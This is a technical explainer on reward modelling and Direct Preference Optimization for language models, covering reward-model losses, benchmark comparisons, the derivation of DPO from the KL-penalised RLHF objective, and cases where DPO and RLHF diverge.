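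The first term is higher for responses that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. Suppose β = 0.05 and the policy writes a 40-token response, giving every token 1.65 times the probability that π_ref gave it. Each token adds about 0.5 to the log ratio, for a total of about 20, so the penalty is about 0.05 × 20 = 1. The change improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than 1.

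Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model learned from. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason in the story task, where they asked annotators to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Even with the penalty, a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem known as overoptimisation. The objective has an exact solution, which DPO uses to avoid training a separate reward model.

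Training InstructGPT on human preferences made it worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by adding another term to the objective, which trained the policy to also predict ordinary text from its original training data. Annotators liked the responses about as much with this term as without it.

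Developers often re-centre the rewards before reinforcement learning. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so a freshly trained reward model might give typical responses an average of 7 or −40. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward. A positive score then means roughly "better than a typical human answer", and the learning algorithm doesn't have to estimate a large offset.

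Rescaling is different, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model repeatedly during a run, and each time they set its variance to 1 as well as its mean to 0. Otherwise, the penalty could have become stronger or weaker whenever the reward model changed.

### Using the strength of a preference

Annotators often record whether a response is slightly better or much better, and the standard loss ignores the difference. Meta's Llama 2 used it by subtracting a margin m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

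loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

Lambert gives the example of two responses rated 5 and 2, which gives a margin of 3. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the margin raises the pair's weight from 0.12 to 0.73, and training keeps widening the gap. One drawback is that the gap no longer equals the log odds of a win. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

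Soft labels use the level of agreement instead. They weight each outcome by the share of annotators who chose it, which extends the way Christiano and colleagues handled ties. A split vote therefore sets a finite target for the gap between the two rewards. Soft labels can conflict with margins when every annotator finds one response slightly better, because the soft label pushes the gap towards an enormous value while the margin requires only a small one.

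### Pairs or scores?

An annotator who can say how much better a response is could also give each response a score, and the network could learn to predict the scores by minimising squared error. This is regression, and it needs no model of choice. Earlier comparisons of regression with learning from pairs used different data for each method, so any difference in results could have come from either the method or the data.

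In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, which left about 6,800 for training. They started every model from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must score the better of two responses higher.

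| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |
| Written justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |

Multiplying the loss by the strength of preference has the same effect as repeating the stronger pairs two or three times. With that change, Bradley-Terry came within 0.3 points of regression, which is less than the sampling error on a test of this size. The standard loss was 1.5 points behind, so pairs seem to have matched scores only when they included the strength of preference. The two kinds of data were partly complementary, which may be why training on both worked best. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently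 preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to Bradley-Terry. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), regression outperformed it by a large margin across many starting models, though by much less with the stronger ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that ordinary classifiers generally did better too. It also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, with an existing reward model judging the responses instead of people. Losses other than Bradley-Terry clearly work, and the results with stronger starting models suggest that the choice of loss matters less as language models improve.

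### Which reward models still use the loss?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that the old Bradley-Terry loss can still compete. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, they trained a family of open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs, using only the standard form of that loss. They put their effort into the data. People checked a small set of pairs using search engines and AI tools, and language models used those examples to relabel or filter millions more.

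In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. But training on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs let an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In the first round of selection, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

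Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Their results include language models used as judges, which write a choice or rating instead of producing a number from a scalar head.

| Model | Type | Overall | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
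| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Bradley-Terry | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | Judge | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| QRM (Gemma 2, 27B) | Quantile regression | 76.7 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 95.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model has the highest overall score despite being much smaller than LMUnit, but Gemini beats it by 12 points on maths. These results are from 2025, and the general-purpose judges have since had stronger successors. QRM's scores also mean something different from the others, because the outputs of a quantile regression can't be read as Plackett-Luce rewards, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) points out.

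A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will provide a good training signal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses, and the quality of the picks correlated closely with benchmark score (0.87). They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers barely helped because they had started from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Developers are therefore better off training their own reward model with a leading model's recipe than downloading that model.

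### Judges that reason before they score

A label shows which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models therefore come to rely on surface features that correlate with winning. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one earlier 70-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer 92% of the time when that answer had the more appealing style, but only 54% when the wrong answer did. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 97% and 86.5% in the same two conditions, so better data removed much of the problem without a change to the loss.

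A generative reward model instead writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can work through a proof or trace a program's steps. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with objectively correct answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest setting, against 80.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. o3-mini got every coding pair right, against 78.6% for Skywork, but did worse on knowledge questions, at 67.5% against 76.6%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) similarly found that, on long responses, most scalar models reached only about 70% on mathematical reasoning and generative models did better.

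A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs may be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used trained judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size. The policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 when the judge reasoned before answering, and peaked at 961 when the judge answered immediately. In a separate test, the most accurate judge did not produce the best policy.

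Reinforcement learning needs a number, but a written judgment is most naturally a choice. *RRC* (2026) has the generative model rank responses and builds the reward from the ranking, which gave a more reliable signal than asking for scores. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) has one network write the reasoning and a second read it and produce scalar rewards. The second network learns through the Plackett-Luce formula. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also combines scalar and written judgments. A scalar score takes less computation than a written judgment because the model processes the response once and generates no text.

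### Where programs have replaced preferences

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers no longer need to predict a preference. The program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against a set of tests, and reinforcement learning can use the result as the reward. Lambert treats this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a separate stage of training alongside preference tuning. Developers now use it for much of the training that improves reasoning in mathematics and programming.

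The benchmark results help explain why. A program can easily check whether a response follows an instruction such as "answer without the letter u", but the best Bradley-Terry model in the table picks the right response to such prompts only two times in three. If used for training, that model would often reward a policy for disobeying the instruction.

According to Liu and colleagues, reward models are still needed because programs can't check most of what people ask for in an essay, advice or a conversation. Preference tuning still shapes tone, format and what Lambert calls "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". A single request can need both a program's check and a reward model, since code that passes every test may still be unreadable.

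## How does DPO train a model without a separate reward model?

The PPO stage of RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation and is hard to get right. The software typically holds three or four networks in memory. These are the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and often a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. The policy also has to generate new responses throughout training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues and listed more than 20 details that a working version needs. For example, they had to switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, because it made the KL penalty unreliable. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that in May 2023 many groups were still struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and that most models described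 as "aligned" had only learned to imitate examples.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fit a policy to people's choices without training a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. The KL-penalised objective of RLHF has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Solving this formula for the reward lets the Bradley-Terry loss be written in terms of the policy, which can then be trained directly on the choices.

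### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over every possible response. Since r = β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))].

The denominator looks like a policy, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), turns it into one:

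π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best policy minimises the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore π*. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gets the same formula by setting the derivative of J to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

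The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by Z, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the multipliers are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, Z is 1.154, and the best policy's probabilities are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for A is e^10, about 22,000, and the best policy writes A more than 99.9% of the time.

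This formula is older than DPO. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds for any source of reward, including a program that checks answers.

The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^188 possible responses of 40 tokens. Sampling from the reference policy gives an estimate, but when β is small, rare responses with high rewards can dominate the sum, and a sample will usually miss them. DPO avoids having to calculate Z(x). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) later made Z(x) easy to calculate by converting each reward to its quantile among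 the rewards of the reference policy's responses. This works because Z(x) depends only on how those rewards are distributed.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is easy to compute for any response, and the second is the intractable one. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes β log Z(x):

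P(y1 ≻ y2) = σ(β log(π*(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π*(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))).

This is the same freedom that makes the zero point of a reward model arbitrary.

The right-hand side now contains the policy and no separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy π that they are training, and choose its parameters by maximum likelihood. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

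loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the usual reward-model loss, with the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) in place of the output of a scalar head. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each pair requires four sums, one from the policy and one from the reference policy for each response. Training doesn't require generating any responses. Because the reference policy never changes, a developer can compute its sums in advance and then train with only the policy in memory.

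The trained policy also works as a reward model. Huang and colleagues note that anyone with both the policy and the reference model can score a response by computing its implicit reward. This is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

### One pair, worked through

Training starts with π equal to π_ref. Every implicit reward is then zero, so the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

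Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy's log-probability is 2 nats above the reference policy's for the chosen response and 3 nats below it for the rejected one. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted preference is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47.

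With β = 0.5, the same changes in probability would give a margin of 2.5 and a predicted preference of 0.92. The pair would already be well fitted, so further training on it would change the policy little. With a larger β, a smaller change in the policy is enough to fit the same choices, which is how DPO keeps the policy close to the reference without an explicit penalty.

The margin measures movement away from the reference policy, so a positive margin doesn't mean the policy now favours the chosen response. If the reference policy was e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely to write the rejected response, the 5-nat shift in the example leaves the rejected response about 150 times more likely. The exact solution of RLHF has the same property, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a serious flaw in DPO. In that solution, the log odds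 between two responses are the reference policy's log odds plus the difference in reward divided by β, so a large enough bias in the reference policy outweighs the reward.

### What each update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Gradient descent moves against this, so the bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The sigmoid in front is the same weight as in the training of a reward model, the probability given to the opposite choice. For the pair above, it is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. If the policy had moved the wrong way by the same amount, it would be 0.62.

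The reference policy appears only in this weight, because its probabilities are fixed and contribute nothing to the bracket. Removing the weight therefore removes the reference policy from training and leaves an older method called unlikelihood training, which raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x).

Rafailov and colleagues tried that method, with an adjustable coefficient on the second term. It was usable for continuing film reviews, but on summaries of Reddit posts the model broke down and wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They left the method out of their summary and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, so the evidence for the breakdown is a few printed samples with no measured score. The breakdown happens because a log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training can keep reducing the loss for ever by making rejected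 responses less likely. Those responses are mostly ordinary English, so the model gets worse at writing ordinary English in general. The weight limits this because a pair has almost no effect on training once its margin is large.

SLiC-HF, a method from about the same time as DPO, stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the chosen one leads by a fixed margin of log-probability. DPO instead limits the push with a weight that follows from the Bradley-Terry model and the RLHF objective. SLiC-HF also keeps training the model to imitate good responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF alongside other early methods that avoid reinforcement learning.

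The bracketed term describes the update from a single pair. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. This gap can widen even when both responses become less likely, which is one way DPO differs from RLHF in practice.

### Every reward has an implicit twin

DPO writes the reward as β log(π/π_ref), where the probabilities must add up to 1, whereas a scalar head can output any number. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses nothing important under this constraint. They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), and show that every reward is equivalent to exactly one implicit reward. Like re-centring a reward model, adding such a term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

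The existence half of the proof takes one step. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives β log(π*/π_ref), where π* is the best policy for r. This is an implicit reward, and it differs from r only by a term in x. In the example with β = 1, log Z is 0.143, so the rewards 1, 0 and −1 become 0.857, −0.143 and −1.143, and the gaps between them stay the same.

To show uniqueness, suppose two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x), a function of the prompt alone. Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) e^(f(x)/β) for every response y. Each side sums to 1 over all responses, so e^(f(x)/β) = 1, which gives f(x) = 0 and π′ = π.

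Rafailov and colleagues see a practical benefit in fixing this constant, because the implicit reward then needs no correction for the unknown offset β log Z(x). In PPO, that offset makes the gradient noisy unless it is estimated, for example by a critic or from the score of a human-written response.

The theorem requires β to be positive and π_ref to give every response some probability, which a language model's final layer does automatically. It also assumes that the policy class can represent any distribution over responses to each prompt, as a table with a separate adjustable entry for every prompt and response could. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to represent π*, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace several failures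 of DPO to this assumption.

For DPO to end up with the same policy as RLHF, the comparisons must also pin down a single answer:

- They have to cover all the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique best policy when every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison. Otherwise there are many, according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). If people only ever compare A with B, halving the probabilities of both and giving the rest to C leaves the loss unchanged.
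- There have to be enough of them, with some disagreement. If A wins every time, the best-fitting margin is infinite, just as it is for a reward model.
- Training has to reach the minimum of the loss.

The match between DPO and RLHF holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, because both methods fit the same formula to the same data. If the formula is wrong, both methods have the same error. The Bradley-Terry assumption matters for the claim that the reward they learn is the one people actually have.

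The derivation also treats a whole response as one choice, whereas PPO for language models usually treats each token as a separate action. Rafailov, Hejna and Park (2024), in *From r to Q*, rederived DPO at the token level. Under this interpretation, the log ratio for each token carries information about how much that token contributed, so DPO can divide credit within a response even though people judge only the whole response.

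### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continued film reviews in a positive tone, from openings of two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier provided the reward and labelled the training pairs, six for each of 25,000 openings. They ran DPO, PPO and several simpler methods with different settings, 22 runs in all, and recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's scores. DPO and PPO have the same objective here, so the result compares how well each optimises it. The task was unusually clean because the classifier always labelled the higher-scoring continuation as preferred.

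The next test used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Training started from a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always writes its most probable next token, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β for this task, so more tuning might have improved DPO's results.

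A four-point lead depends heavily on the judge, so the DPO paper checked GPT-4's judgements against those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. Each comparison was between a method's summary and one from PPO at its best temperature. GPT-4 judged the summaries either on how well they covered the important points or, with a longer prompt, on concision as well.

| Summary compared with PPO's best | People prefer it | GPT-4, concise question | GPT-4, simple question |
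|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned model before preference training, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

GPT-4 favoured PPO over DPO with the simple question and DPO over PPO with the concise one. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise question for their main results because its win rates were closer to people's. People preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of judgments, which is the best evidence in the paper that those summaries were better. But with 272 judgments of about 150 pairs, 58% is only two to three standard errors above an even split. On individual pairs comparing DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often (67%) as people agreed with each other (65%).

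Rafailov and colleagues tested the policies on unfamiliar text by having them summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries supplied with the articles. At temperature 0, DPO had a win rate of 0.36 and PPO 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. Both policies usually lost to the supplied summaries, but DPO did better than PPO even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

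The last task was dialogue, which used Anthropic's 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. No suitable starting model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses. They used the result as the reference policy and tested it on conversations with a single exchange. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen ones. It did about as well as, or better than, sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for everyday use.

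Some of those chosen responses were poor. In one example, a user asked for 7 plus 2 and the annotator preferred the response "11". The DPO model correctly answered 9 but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picked 11 and called it the correct answer.

The dialogue test provides little evidence about PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO model for it. They downloaded one from a well-known source and could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in. A better-tuned PPO later reversed the ranking and beat DPO on the same data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models by both methods, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

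Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters and left larger models to future work. According to Lambert, developers took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well, including much lower learning rates than they were used to. Developers then used DPO to train two good chat models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, and by 2024 they had used it or a variant on Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

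## When does DPO give a different result from RLHF?

Real training violates most of the conditions under which DPO and RLHF have the same best policy. Annotators usually label each pair once, so the data contains no disagreement about a pair. The data also has only a few responses to each prompt, and the network can't represent every policy. Some of the resulting errors affect RLHF just as much, but others are specific to DPO.

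### When one response always wins

Let h measure how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response, relative to the rejected one:

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(βh). If y_w wins every recorded comparison with y_l, the loss keeps falling toward zero as h goes to infinity, where the policy gives y_l zero probability. This holds for every positive β, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy can move.

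A small sample can produce this problem even when people disagree (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). If 80% of people prefer y1, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator will always produce a one-sided record.

A reward model fitted to the same record would also need an infinite reward gap to minimise its loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because reward models underfit. Suppose the reward model stops at a gap of 3, and the reference policy writes the two responses equally often. RLHF favours the winner by e³, or about 20 to 1, with β = 1, but by only about 2.7 to 1 with β = 3, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference. Stopping DPO when βh reaches 3 would give the same odds. However, RLHF lets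 developers limit the rewards in a separate stage before optimising the policy, while DPO relies on stopping at the right time.

### A squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to how much the objective rewards near-certainty. They wrote a general objective that maximises the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Here y comes from the policy, y′ from whatever produced the comparison data, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log odds of a win. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% then adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

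Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. The same two improvements now add 0.1 and 0.009, and no response can earn more than 1. The objective leads to a squared loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each choice in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the rejected response first it is 0. Minimising (h − 1/β)² + h² gives the midpoint, h = 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵ ≈ 148 and then stops.

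Suppose there are two responses, y1 and y2, that the reference policy generates equally often, and raters always prefer y1. IPO's optimal policy generates y1 with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% for β = 10, 62% for β = 1 and 99.3% for β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy generates y1 100% of the time for all three values of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps. The experiments did not include a language model. The data contained one comparison of each pair, and the outcomes ranked the three responses consistently. DPO converged on the top response at every β they tried, while a large β kept IPO close to the reference policy. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. This should happen often in real data, where many responses appear in only one comparison.

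A finite target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking of two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. With β = 0.1, this happens if the reference policy made the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one.

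### When the network cannot represent the best policy

In their misspecification argument, Gopalan and colleagues treat the rewards of all possible responses as a point in a space with one dimension per response. Each setting of the network's parameters gives one set of implicit rewards, and together these sets form a surface. The network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so the surface fills very little of the space and the true reward usually lies off it.

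Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(y, y′) × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared the pair. If the true reward lies on the surface, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

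The example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. This policy can't make the first response more likely without making the second less likely.

Suppose β = 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their true reward gap is 1 and their implicit reward gap is βθ, so DPO sets θ to about 0.5. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls to 0.88. RLHF with the true reward would move θ to about −0.33 and raise the average to 1.13. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would set θ to −0.25 and raise the average to 1.09. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so DPO's results differ only because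 of which pairs were compared.

This failure doesn't depend on scarce data or poor optimisation. The example assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability. It also assumes that RLHF has learned the true reward, but a real reward model is also a finite network and can be misspecified.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would leave RLHF's best policy the same, at least for small movements away from the reference policy. In the example, the numbers added to the first two responses must be equal. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the added numbers supply. The policy therefore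 moves towards the best response whichever pairs people compared.

One test of AuxDPO used Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on general preference data, the model scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on the benchmark's own questions narrowed the gap between DPO and AuxDPO, which scored 46.6% and 52.0%. The experiment did not include RLHF, so it doesn't show how much AuxDPO reduces the difference between DPO and RLHF.

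### Preferences that no reward can express

A larger network can represent more rewards, but some preferences don't correspond to any set of rewards. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study these preferences in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, they add up to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 instead.

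Preferences can also break the Bradley-Terry rule without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, the order is consistent, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to about 1 instead of 0.

Wills and colleagues define triangle-curl as the average square of this sum over random triples of responses. They prove that the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus an error that shrinks as the network grows. If all the true and predicted probabilities stay at least δ away from 0 and 1, the excess is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, however large the network.

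For the cycle, drawing triples at random with replacement gives a triangle-curl of about 0.96 and an upper limit of 0.040 on the excess. The best fit predicts 50% for every pair and has an actual excess of 0.038. A reward model has the same error, so this kind of misspecification is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO.

### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if, for every pair in the data, RLHF's best policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. This requires the reference policy's log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to be greater than −(r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the condition fails if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 5 nats.

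But DPO's derivation doesn't need this condition, and RLHF's best policy gets the same bias from the reference policy, so both methods have this limitation.

DPO's weight on each pair, σ(−βh), shrinks as the policy moves towards the chosen response, even if the rejected one is still more likely. Training can therefore slow down before the chosen response becomes the more likely of the two.

Constrained preference optimisation (CPO), an alternative from Yang and colleagues, subtracts a margin from βh before applying the sigmoid, so training has to move the policy further. The margin is larger when the reference policy gives the two responses low probabilities. CPO changes the RLHF objective as well as the loss, because it adds an explicit reward for favouring chosen responses.

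### Responses outside the data

The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over responses the policy generates, so it applies to anything the policy might produce, whereas the DPO loss is computed only on responses in the data. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where y1 is preferred to y2 in the data and the reference policy never generates y3. A policy that generates y1 10% of the time and y3 90% of the time can minimise the DPO loss, since it never generates y2 and the loss ignores y3. PPO would not produce this policy, because giving any probability to y3 makes the KL penalty infinite.

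A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty on y3 would be large but finite. The example is still relevant to ordinary training, because any probability lost by the responses in the data must go to responses that people never compared.

### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 nats and that of the rejected response by 20. The margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had gained 5 nats and the rejected response had lost 5.

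Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement" and investigate where the lost probability goes in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Some displacement is consistent with RLHF. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the best policy for β = 1 produces response B 43% of the time, down from 50% under the reference policy, although people prefer B to C. The lost probability goes to A, which is better than both. Displacement is harmful when the probability goes to worse responses.

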